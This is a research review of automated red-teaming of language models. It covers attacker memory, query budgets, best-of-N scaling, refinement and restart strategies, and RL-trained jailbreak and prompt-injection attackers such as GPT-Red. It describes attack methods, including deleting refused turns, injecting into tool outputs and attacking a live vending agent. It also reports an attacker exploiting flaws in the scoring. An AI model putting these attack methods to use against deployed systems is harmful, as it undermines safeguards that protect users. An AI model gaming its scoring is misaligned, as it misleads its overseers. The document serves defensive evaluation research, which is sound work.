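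The test used three open-weight models as targets and 150 goals, with up to 80 attempts each. MemoAttack succeeded on 95.3% of goals against Kimi K2.5, 96.7% against MiniMax M2.1 and 93.3% against Qwen3.5, which was 10 to 12 percentage points better than the best baseline on each. Its lead was larger when fewer attempts were allowed. In the table below, the baseline is the strongest one for each target, and the percentages are shares of goals.

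| Target | MemoAttack, 10 attempts | Baseline, 10 attempts | MemoAttack, 20 attempts | Baseline, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.7% | 23.3% | 94.7% | 64.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 75.3% | 32.7% | 96.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% | 62.0% |

The ablations on Qwen3.5 show that a library is worth little without a good way to choose from it.

| Version | ASR (share of goals) | Mean attempts per successful goal |
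|---|---|---|
| Full MemoAttack | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No new techniques, only reuse | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No promotion or retirement | 82.0% | 21.2 |
| Memory, but random selection | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |

Random selection from the library recovered only 6.7 of the 21.3 points that memory added, and it did not reduce the number of attempts on goals where the attack succeeded. Results varied considerably between the three groups of 50 goals, so the 6.7-point gain is uncertain.

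Building the memory also takes attempts. MemoAttack first made 1,145 attempts on 100 other goals, which the counts above leave out. In a longer test on Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per goal fell from 19.7 over the first 50 goals to 10.9 over the last 50 of 400. With the initial attempts included, the average was about 43 for the first 50 goals and 17 for all 400. A tester with only a few dozen goals might do better without the memory. The initial attempts would be easier to justify if techniques learned on one target worked on another, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

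Failures can be worth storing as well. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes a separate store for goals on which the attacker used up its budget, along with its attempts at them. The system uses these to develop new techniques. SIR's library consists of general lessons from unsuccessful attacks.

When the attacker's memory carries over between goals, the results are no longer independent, because success on the 300th goal depends partly on the previous 299. The order of the goals might also affect the results, so the attacker's memory needs to be reset before each full repetition of the test. Wallace and colleagues did this in one of their tests of GPT-Red. The attacker worked through ten tasks in an order it chose, carrying lessons from one to the next, and they repeated the whole exercise three times from independent starting states.

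### What memory costs the attacker

A full transcript gets longer with every attempt, and long inputs make attackers less effective and more expensive to run. PLAGUE's results on o3 stopped improving after six turns. With a very long context, its attacker began to lose track of earlier turns, drift from the goal and make poor use of the feedback. To limit this, PLAGUE summarises every reply except the latest. Discarding the record entirely can increase token use. In R³'s ablation, the version without memory of its failures used the most tokens, probably because it kept repeating similar prompts.

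The more serious problem is attacker drift, in which the attacker gradually stops pursuing its goal. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues saw it in preliminary 30-round conversations. By rounds 20 to 30, their attacker was thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights" and asking for nothing harmful. The attacker had been fine-tuned on single prompts, and they think the growing record of polite replies led it to copy their style. Shortening the conversations to ten rounds and adding an instruction to stay on the goal reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

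A summary doesn't prevent drift either. In one of R³'s failed runs, the attacker was supposed to get an extremist manifesto out of GPT-4o. It soon turned to Spanish cooking and Swedish folk music, and by the tenth turn it was asking for a call to action to support the nyckelharpa, a Swedish keyed fiddle. The target complied, and every reply had a risk score of zero. According to Novikova and colleagues, the state had recorded the new topic as the productive direction, so each update led the attacker further away. They suggest that the state include a measure of distance from the original task.

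The same example suggests a drawback of giving the two sides different memories. The attacker's second message refers to an earlier discussion of cooking and music that isn't in the conversation. In another published R³ conversation, the attacker praises a "previous portrayal" in its second message, but the target wrote no such portrayal there. Most likely, both messages refer to exchanges that the program had removed. The state lists what worked and what failed, but not what the target can still see. PAIR avoids this confusion by telling its attacker that the target sees only the current prompt.

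All of these faults make the target look safer than it is. A run that ends in praise of the nyckelharpa counts as a failed attack, even though the attacker wasn't attacking for most of the run. TAP's check for off-topic prompts would catch this kind of drift. PLAGUE instead includes relevance in its scoring, as four of the ten points, and a reply unrelated to the goal also gets no points for practicality or detail.

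### When the target remembers too

Whether a reset is realistic depends on who the attacker represents. Someone who sends a malicious email to a thousand people reaches a thousand separate sessions, none of which contains earlier versions of the email. A full reset models this case well, and also that of a customer who can open a new chat at any time, as long as the service treats each chat separately.

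Backtracking assumes more, because the attacker has to be able to remove a single exchange and keep the rest. Developers who use a model through an API can usually do this, but a service that stores the conversation on its own servers may not allow it. An assistant that remembers facts between chats may also carry traces of earlier attempts into a new chat.

The service may also monitor for repeated attempts even if the target keeps no memory of earlier sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a monitor that compares requests across accounts also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reuse variants of the same attack. Clearing the target's session does not clear such a monitor's record of earlier requests.

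Novikova and colleagues propose turning this into a defence. A service could keep a record of refused and abandoned exchanges, or a short summary of them, and show it to the model or to a monitor. The attacker could still learn from each refusal, but it could no longer hide the refusal from the target. Their ablation suggests this could help, since R³ lost about 15 points when failed turns stayed in the conversation. They haven't tested the defence, however, and an attacker could try to escape the record by opening a new account. The defence could also hurt ordinary users, because a model that wrongly refuses a harmless question might then be more likely to refuse the user's next questions.

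A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible should still reset the target, for the same reason that OpenAI lets its attacker read hidden reasoning. But to learn what a persistent outsider could achieve, the tester has to repeat the search on the complete service, with records and monitors on and nothing cleared between attempts.

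## How should a limited number of attempts be spent?

An attacker with 100 queries can make 100 separate attempts at a goal, keep revising a single attempt, or divide the queries between several lines of attack. Separate attempts are the easiest to analyse, because each has the same chance of success whatever happened before it.

### Independent attempts

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N independent attempts with no feedback between them. If each succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

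1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, this gives 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for 100. The target is equally robust in all three cases, and only the number of attempts differs.

The calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the goals have p = 4% and the other half have p = 0, so no number of attempts will achieve them. The average success rate of a single attempt is still 2%.

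| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

The overall success rate doesn't distinguish these two targets after ten attempts per goal, but after 100 attempts their rates differ by 38 percentage points.

Real sets of goals are more varied than this. In another invented example, four equal groups of goals have p = 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average success rate is 19% after ten attempts, 43% after 100 and 68% after 1,000. The first 90 extra attempts add 24 points and the next 900 add only 25, because attacks on the easy goals have already succeeded and each remaining group needs about ten times as many attempts as the one before.

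Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that real curves flatten because some prompts are very hard. Earlier experiments had found that average success follows a power law, −log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b), where ASR@k is the share of goals with at least one success in k attempts. When success is already high, multiplying the attempts by ten divides the remaining failures by a fixed factor. This was puzzling because the formula for a single goal predicts that failures fall exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at 159 harmful prompts tried on models from 2024 and found the exponential fall on each prompt. The power law appears only in the average, when enough prompts have a tiny chance of success. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law because every prompt eventually worked on it, so there was no group of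 very hard prompts to slow the rise in average success.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

The data on those 159 prompts came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced an attack that makes random changes to a prompt until one version works. The paper also used the power law to forecast success from a tenth of the attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast from the number of successes on each goal. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and estimate α and β from n attempts per goal. Their preferred forecast for a larger number N is

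ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attacker has achieved 60% of its goals within 100 attempts per goal (invented numbers). If α = 0.4, the forecast share achieved within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. If α = 0.1, it is 68%. A small α means that many goals are close to impossible, so extra attempts achieve less.

This method used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for the simple baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the prompt were less successful than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

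A Beta distribution has no goals at exactly p = 0, so the forecast always climbs towards 100%. In the example where half the goals are impossible, it would eventually be wrong by 50 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) objects instead that the power law itself is only approximate. In experiments on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent b drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli's alternative assumes fewer extremely hard prompts than a Beta distribution does, and it predicted the results of 10,000 attempts from at most 100 variations of each prompt. If this alternative is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will tend to underestimate how vulnerable a target is to a very persistent attacker.

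All these forecasts need independent attempts. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks such as PAIR, in which one attempt influences the next.

### Is it better to resample or to refine?

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes each attempt without using the results of earlier ones. Sequential refinement uses those results, which can raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, as the run goes on. As an invented example, suppose p stays at 2% in best-of-N sampling, but in refinement starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. After two attempts, refinement has a 5% chance of at least one success, compared with 4% for best-of-N. After ten, it has a 49% chance, compared with 18%. But p can also fall during refinement, as it probably did when PAIR's attacker got stuck on one kind of prompt in very long runs.

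Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in their work on GPT-Red. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They prompted it to red-team without training it for the task. The target was a GPT-5 series model. Each test conversation contained an instruction from a high-priority source, such as the developer, and the attacker had to write a lower-priority message that made the target break it. For example, the developer might tell the target to answer only in English, and the attacker would try to get a reply in French.

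The attacker used its queries either on independent attempts or on sequential ones, in which it could see the earlier results. A test case counted as a success if at least one attempt worked. Success rose with the number of queries in both cases, but the sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. The description of the result does not include the size of the gap.

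This is good evidence that a capable attacker can use feedback well, because the comparison used the same attacker and the same number of queries. But the feedback was unusually rich. The tool that runs the target can return the target's full trajectory and token probabilities, along with comments from judge models. An outsider who sees only a refusal would have less to learn from. Independent attempts can also run at the same time, which matters if the tester is limited by time rather than queries.

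*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues, by contrast, that repeated sampling may explain much of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks. A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten chances to get the reply it wants. If sending a single message ten times would work as well, gradually steering the conversation adds nothing.

Novikova and colleagues reply with two results from R³, their attack that deletes failed exchanges from the target's conversation but keeps them in the attacker's memory. The first compares R³ with rivals that were allowed far more queries. Against GPT-4o, a single run of R³, with at most 20 queries, succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench tasks. The best of the other multi-turn attacks reached 15.6% in five runs, with up to 100 queries in total. R³ also had the higher success rate in this comparison on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3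 70B. Novikova and colleagues write in their discussion that this was true of four of the six targets, but their results table supports only these three.

In the ablation, removing the memory of failed turns lowered R³'s score by about 15 points with the same number of retries. Resampling alone can't explain that drop, because it doesn't use any memory of earlier attempts.

The reply shows that memory helps R³, but it doesn't refute Yang and colleagues. All the rivals in the first comparison were multi-turn attacks, so that comparison doesn't show whether R³ would beat a single message sent many times. Novikova and colleagues leave that test to future work. In the ablation, R³ kept about 70% of its success without remembering its failures. Repeated tries may well account for most of the success of multi-turn attacks, while memory adds a useful amount.

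*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that resampling whole conversations is effective. It compares two ways of varying repeated runs. XTeaming prepares a pool of strategies and uses a new one for each run. Crescendo always escalates gradually, so its runs differ only because the attacker model's wording is partly random. Both used the same rules for revising messages and for retrying or restarting. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while XTeaming improved more slowly and ended with a similar rate.

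Random variation was therefore enough to make a new run worthwhile, without a list of new ideas. But within each run, both attackers wrote every message in response to the target's earlier replies. The experiment supports combining refinement within a run with a fresh start between runs. PAIR's 30 streams of three rounds each are an early version of this combination.

### What do 100 attempts find that ten miss?

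*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured how success grows in a long search with feedback. In each attempt, the program sends the target an invented conversation as a single query, including replies that the target never wrote. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 5 and explains the score. To write the next conversation, the attacker sees up to two earlier ones with their scores and explanations. The program usually picks high-scoring examples but gives every score level some chance, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

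They ran up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. In their paper, "ASR@4" and "ASR@5" refer to judge scores, not numbers of attempts. A score of 4 means a nearly complete harmful answer, and a score of 5 means a complete one. The table shows the share of goals that reached each score within 10, 50 and 100 attempts.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5: 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5: 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
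|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |

The number of attempts needed depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack. If a score of 4 counts, ten attempts seem almost enough for Llama 3.1 70B. If only a complete answer counts, the search succeeds on 36% of the 50 goals within ten attempts and on 90% within 100.

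Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient. This is true of the weaker targets, but on gpt-oss-120B the share of goals with a complete answer rose by 18 percentage points between attempts 10 and 50 and by 26 between 50 and 100. A tester who stopped at attempt 50 would have missed more than a third of the failures found by attempt 100.

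That late rise may mean the search was learning. With independent attempts, the expected number of new successes per attempt can only fall over time, because the easiest goals are solved first. Here the observed rate rose slightly, from about 0.23 goals per attempt to 0.26. But these rates are based on only 9 and 13 goals, so chance could explain the difference, and the experiment has no best-of-N run for comparison. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, was also the most robust target in the table, so it graded its own responses.

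### Which attack should come next?

A tester who already has a collection of attacks faces a different choice. With 30 methods to hand and only five attempts per goal, the order in which to try them matters a great deal. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares three guides to that order:

- **Past success** ranks the attacks by how often each worked on an earlier set of 50 prompts.
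- **Semantic fit** is the judgement of a language model, GPT-4o, which reads the goal and a short description of each attack and of the target.
- **Live feedback** raises or lowers an attack's place according to its results on earlier goals in the same test.

Live feedback from one goal affects only later goals, because the program fixes the order of attacks before it starts on a goal. It then tries them in turn until one succeeds or the five attempts run out. To use live feedback without semantic fit, the program uses Thompson sampling, as MemoAttack does to choose techniques from its library.

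The table gives the results on GPT-5.2, alone and behind two defences: Llama Guard, a classifier, and Backtranslation, which tries to reconstruct the intent behind a request. The first number is the share of goals on which the first attack worked, and the second is the share on which at least one of five attacks worked.

| Guides used | No added defence | Backtranslation | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
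| Past success | 36% / 77% | 12% / 62% | 3% / 19% |
| Past success and semantic fit | 39% / 79% | 31% / 67% | 5% / 28% |
| Past success and live feedback | 43% / 78% | 25% / 62% | 5% / 25% |
| All three | 44% / 80% | 39% / 67% | 14% / 35% |

Without an added defence, choosing attacks by past success alone works nearly as well over five attempts as combining it with semantic fit and live feedback. But the ranking by past success goes out of date when the defence changes. When Llama Guard was added, the attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and the one previously in seventh place became the best. Semantic fit and live feedback then helped much more, but five attempts using all three guides still failed on about two-thirds of the goals.

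Live feedback is also a good substitute for past results. When the program had none for GPT-5.2, a random order succeeded within five attempts on 19% of goals, semantic fit on 55% and live feedback on 64%. Combining semantic fit with live feedback gave 61%, so adding GPT-4o's assessment of fit didn't improve on feedback alone here.

Experimenting can lower the success rate when the old ranking is still right. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attack worked on 92% of goals when the program followed past success, but on 86% with Thompson sampling, which sometimes tries a less proven attack. The results of live feedback also depend on the order of the goals. Over five orders, Thompson sampling's success within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target and defence.

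Asking a language model to rank the attacks also uses tokens. On GPT-5.2 without an added defence, using all three guides cut the attacks' own token use from 3,535 to 2,446 per goal, but the ranking itself used 11,885. Caching made about 90% of the ranking's input cheaper, yet the remaining tokens still cancel out the saving. Thompson sampling reduced the attacks' token use to 2,426 without calling a model to rank them. The extra ranking makes sense mainly when queries to the target are limited or slow.

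### When should the attacker stop?

A tester with few attempts is likely to miss rare failures. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the tester needs 149 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance is 0.2%, the tester needs about 1,500. In either case, ten failed attempts are weak evidence that the model resists the attack.

A low limit also hurts some attacks more than others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks with up to 50 interactions per goal, following each attack's original design. They then cut the limit to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The results for GPT-5 were as follows.

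| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | Up to 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |

The attacks didn't all use the same judge, so most of these rates can be compared only within a row. Crescendo and ActorBreaker did share a type of judge, and ActorBreaker looks like the stronger of the two with 50 interactions but the weaker with ten. The three attacks that lost most under the low limit were ActorBreaker, which can switch to a new line of questioning when one fails, XTeaming, which can restart with a new strategy, and Chain of Attack, which can backtrack repeatedly. However, the limit removed restarts, retries and interactions together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

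High limits require a lot of compute when the target is an agent, since every attempt means running a whole task. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed about 250 attempts per task for each of two attacks, TAP and a genetic search that evolves a pool of varied candidates. For 40 test tasks, that is up to 10,000 agent runs per attack on each model. They consider such searches good stress tests but impractical for producing thousands of attacks to train a defence on. On their 560 training tasks, the same limit would allow 140,000 runs.

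More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it mistakes a harmless reply for a failure 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, then even when every reply is harmless, the chance of a false success is about 10% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. A false alarm also ends the run early, as in TAP's test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* suggests reducing the classifier's false alarms and resuming its searches from where they stopped, to get a more accurate curve. A tester with a high limit should at least recheck each reported success before closing the run.

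Failures should also influence where the remaining attempts go. In Feng and colleagues' model, after n failures and no success on a goal, the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed is

α / (α + β + n).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values used in a simulation, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 9.1% for an untouched goal, 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100. A tester who wants to find as many failing goals as possible should therefore spread independent attempts evenly across goals, because another attempt is unlikely to succeed on a goal that has already resisted 100. Someone who needs to know whether one particular failure is possible, such as an agent emailing out private data, has to keep trying despite the falling odds.

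### When should it start again?

Refinement makes this decision harder because a failed attempt may teach the attacker something that makes the next one more likely to succeed. After each reply, the attacker can continue the conversation, retry the last message, restart from an earlier point or give up. *MT-JailBench* treats this choice as a separate component of an attack, called flow control. Zhang, Wei and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with XTeaming's rules for revising them and for retrying or restarting. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets. In their ablations, however, the way messages were written made more difference than these rules.

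A sensible rule is to choose the option with the higher chance of success per query. Suppose a stalled run has ten queries left and a 9% chance of success, while a new run takes up to 20 queries and has a 24% chance. These numbers are close to R³'s results for stalled runs and for single runs against GPT-4o. Continuing gives 0.9 percentage points per query and restarting gives 1.2, so the rule favors restarting. But 24% is an average over all goals, and a goal that has already stalled one run is probably harder than average. If a new run on such a goal has less than an 18% chance of success, continuing is better.

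Besides continuing an attempt or starting from scratch, an attacker can branch from promising points. In TAP's ablation, this worked much better than restarting a single chain 40 times. But promising points are hard to recognise, since R³'s judge scores were a poor guide to how close a run was to success once the target had begun to engage.

Few attacks estimate these chances while they run. Most set a fixed limit on retries or rounds, which is easy to reproduce but gives stalled runs the same limit as improving ones. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) describes a trained controller that decides during a test whether another round of editing is useful. A simpler method is to record, over many earlier runs, how often success followed each number of attempts without progress. The attacker then restarts at the point where new runs on similarly hard goals succeeded more often per query than continued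 ones.

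## What changes when the attacker is trained for the job?

PAIR, TAP and R³ use a general-purpose language model as the attacker, and it uses much of its attack budget to find out what works. Reinforcement learning moves part of that search into training. The attacker makes thousands of attempts on training tasks, and a program adjusts the attacker's weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The attacker then starts later runs with what it learned in training.

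Training an attacker reduces the total number of attempts only if the attacker is used on enough goals. Suppose training takes 45,000 attempts and cuts the average search from 100 attempts per goal to ten (invented numbers). Each goal then takes 90 fewer attempts, so it takes 500 goals to make up for the attempts used in training. A tester with 50 goals won't reach that number, but a developer that wants thousands of successful attacks as training data for its next model easily will.

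### Learning from passes and fails

RL-Hammer and PISmith, two trained attackers for prompt injection, learn by a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). As He and colleagues describe it, the attacker writes a group of candidates for one task, and the program runs each on the target and gives it a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Each candidate's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ,

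where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. If two candidates out of eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the attacker more likely to write text like the successes and less likely to write text like the failures.

If all eight candidates in a group fail, the attacker learns nothing, as with the bank's attacker described earlier. If each of K candidates succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. With eight candidates, that is 15% when s = 2% and about 1 in 1,250 when s = 0.01%.

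Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Climbing the Hill* when they trained an attacker with only 4 billion parameters directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker never succeeded. They then trained it on a series of increasingly robust targets. The table shows ASR@10, here the share of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten injections worked.

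| Targets used in training, in order | Success on Luna | Success on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The final target only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Training on an easy target first helps only if the attacker then succeeds occasionally against the next one. Yin and colleagues checked this before training on Terra. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough to learn from. GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target, probably because training on it reinforced the wrong habit. In a published example, the attacker trained on it openly contradicts the user's request, a tactic that robust models have learned to ignore.

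### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues started with a much stronger attacker. They trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Wang and colleagues point to this amount of computation when they compare GPT-Red with search methods that need no attacker training.

The training tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary tasks for agents, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. For prompt injection, one round of training works like this:

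1. The program picks a task, a target, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack, such as the body of one email.
2. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own instructions to the agent.
3. The attacker writes a draft to a file and tests it with the tool described earlier, which can return the target's trajectory, token probabilities and judges' comments. The attacker can revise and test again, up to a limit.
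4. The attacker submits one final attack. The program discards the trial runs and checks that the attack follows the rules.
5. The target resumes its task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task.
6. The program updates the weights of both models.

The attacker is trained through self-play, in which two models improve by training against each other. Only the final attack earns a reward, so the attacker can experiment with drafts without being penalized for failures, and it has a reason to check that a draft works reliably. In one harmless example, the target had to report the first car brand in a message, and the attacker tried to make it report a later one. The attacker wrote a program that sent five versions of its message five times each. Four versions worked every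 time and the fifth worked only once, and the attacker submitted one of the four.

The validity checks use both ordinary programs and language models. An attack may have to match the format of the tool response it replaces or stay within a length limit. Invalid attacks get no reward. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject a prompt that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation, since the target would add nothing to it.

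These checks are necessary because the attacker learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one task, the target's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacker prompted the target to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a breach. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases, so the checks don't catch everything.

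### Why a single target produces narrow attacks

In preliminary experiments with one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward makes this likely because a hundredth success with the same trick earns as much as the first success with a new one, and trying something new risks earning nothing.

When an attacker is trained against many targets with different weaknesses, a trick that works on one may fail on another. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it had found for each on the other eight. Many failed on the other targets, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weakness.

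Training the targets at the same time also helps, because the attacker is no longer rewarded for a trick once the target learns to resist it. Attackers trained against fixed targets were good at breaking those targets but worse on others, and more likely to repeat themselves. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's attacks as diverse based on reading them, but give no measure of their variety.

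The 2022 attacker also repeated itself and kept generating questions about invisibility. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that when earlier automated attackers did produce novel attacks, these often didn't work. *AutoPI* (2026) criticises the practice of rewarding newer trained attackers for each success, and treats the number of distinct working techniques as a separate goal.

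He et al. tested whether narrow attacks make poor training material. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on the same 560 tasks, trained models on each attacker's successes, and then tested those models with three other attacks. PISmith was the stronger attacker against Qwen3-4B, succeeding at least once on 69% of the training tasks compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. The table shows how vulnerable the trained models were, measured as the share of 40 test tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column is for PIPETTE, He et al.'s own attacker.

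| Model and how it was trained | On RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's attacks | On PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying safe examples | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, copying safe examples | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the less robust model in three of the four rows. But each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the difference exceeds two tasks only in the first row. This shows that a more successful attacker doesn't always produce better training data, but not that it usually produces worse data. PIPETTE has a more consistent advantage, beating the better of the other two by three to six tasks in every row. It also collected more attacks, so variety may not fully explain its advantage.

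Simply rewarding varied text doesn't solve the problem. RL-Hammer's attacker satisfied such a reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same strategy. PIPETTE instead has a language model describe how each successful attack works, and builds a dictionary of strategies from the descriptions. Another model grades how well the dictionary explains a new attack, and the program converts the grade to a number E from 0 to 1. The attacker then earns a bonus of

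success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 or 0. A familiar attack with E = 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1 and an unfamiliar one with E = 0.2 earns 0.8, but a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. The program rebuilds the dictionary regularly, so a new strategy stops earning a large bonus once the attacker has used it for a while.

### How much better did training make GPT-Red?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with scenarios and goals that were not in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (July 2026), it succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

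Training accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target. It did much better with the testing tool, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The competition fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so it couldn't measure this strength.

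The ten-task test mentioned earlier better isolates the effect of training, because it compares GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from. Each task was to steal data by attacking a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. With the same tools, both attackers made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks. The results come from three runs of each attacker, though ten tasks is a small set.

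GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first refined its attacks in a simulation that closely matched the real system, then used them on the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, having the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This shows that attacks can transfer from a good simulation to a working product, though an outsider would have to build the simulation first.

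### Does resistance to a known attacker protect against an unknown one?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. OpenAI also repeated the competition exercise, which uses indirect injections (those placed in material the target reads). GPT-Red could develop new attacks against GPT-5.6, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The exercise left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

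These results show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but they may be much weaker evidence about other attackers. Even among OpenAI's own tests, the failure rate varies widely. On a set of direct attacks from an earlier attacker that specialised in one difficult type, GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time, about 80 times the rate for Sol on GPT-Red's direct injections.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on material kept out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of one collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain (such as web search) and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. The rates are low partly because the attacks had succeeded before, and some apparent failures may be scoring errors. Even so, resistance was much weaker on unfamiliar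 material.

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, after a correction for one scoring error. But those attacks were written for older models, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6.

Yin and colleagues' attacker is a better test of how models hold up against an unknown adversary. Outsiders built it without access to any model's internals and published it two months after OpenAI announced GPT-Red. After training against Luna and Terra, it succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of cases for Luna and 45.0% for Terra. It is unclear how much those two models were trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so these results don't directly contradict OpenAI's results for Sol.

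Sol did much better. The attacker, which had never trained on Sol, succeeded in 2.9% of attempts and on 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. This is good evidence that Sol's robustness extends beyond GPT-Red, but Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train the attacker on Sol. On the GitHub test cases, training on Terra raised the attacker's success rate against Terra within ten attempts from 6.1% to 58.3%. Its rate against Sol on the same cases, before any training on Sol, is already 16.7%. Training might not help as much against Sol, but the attacker's current low success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do after training on Sol.

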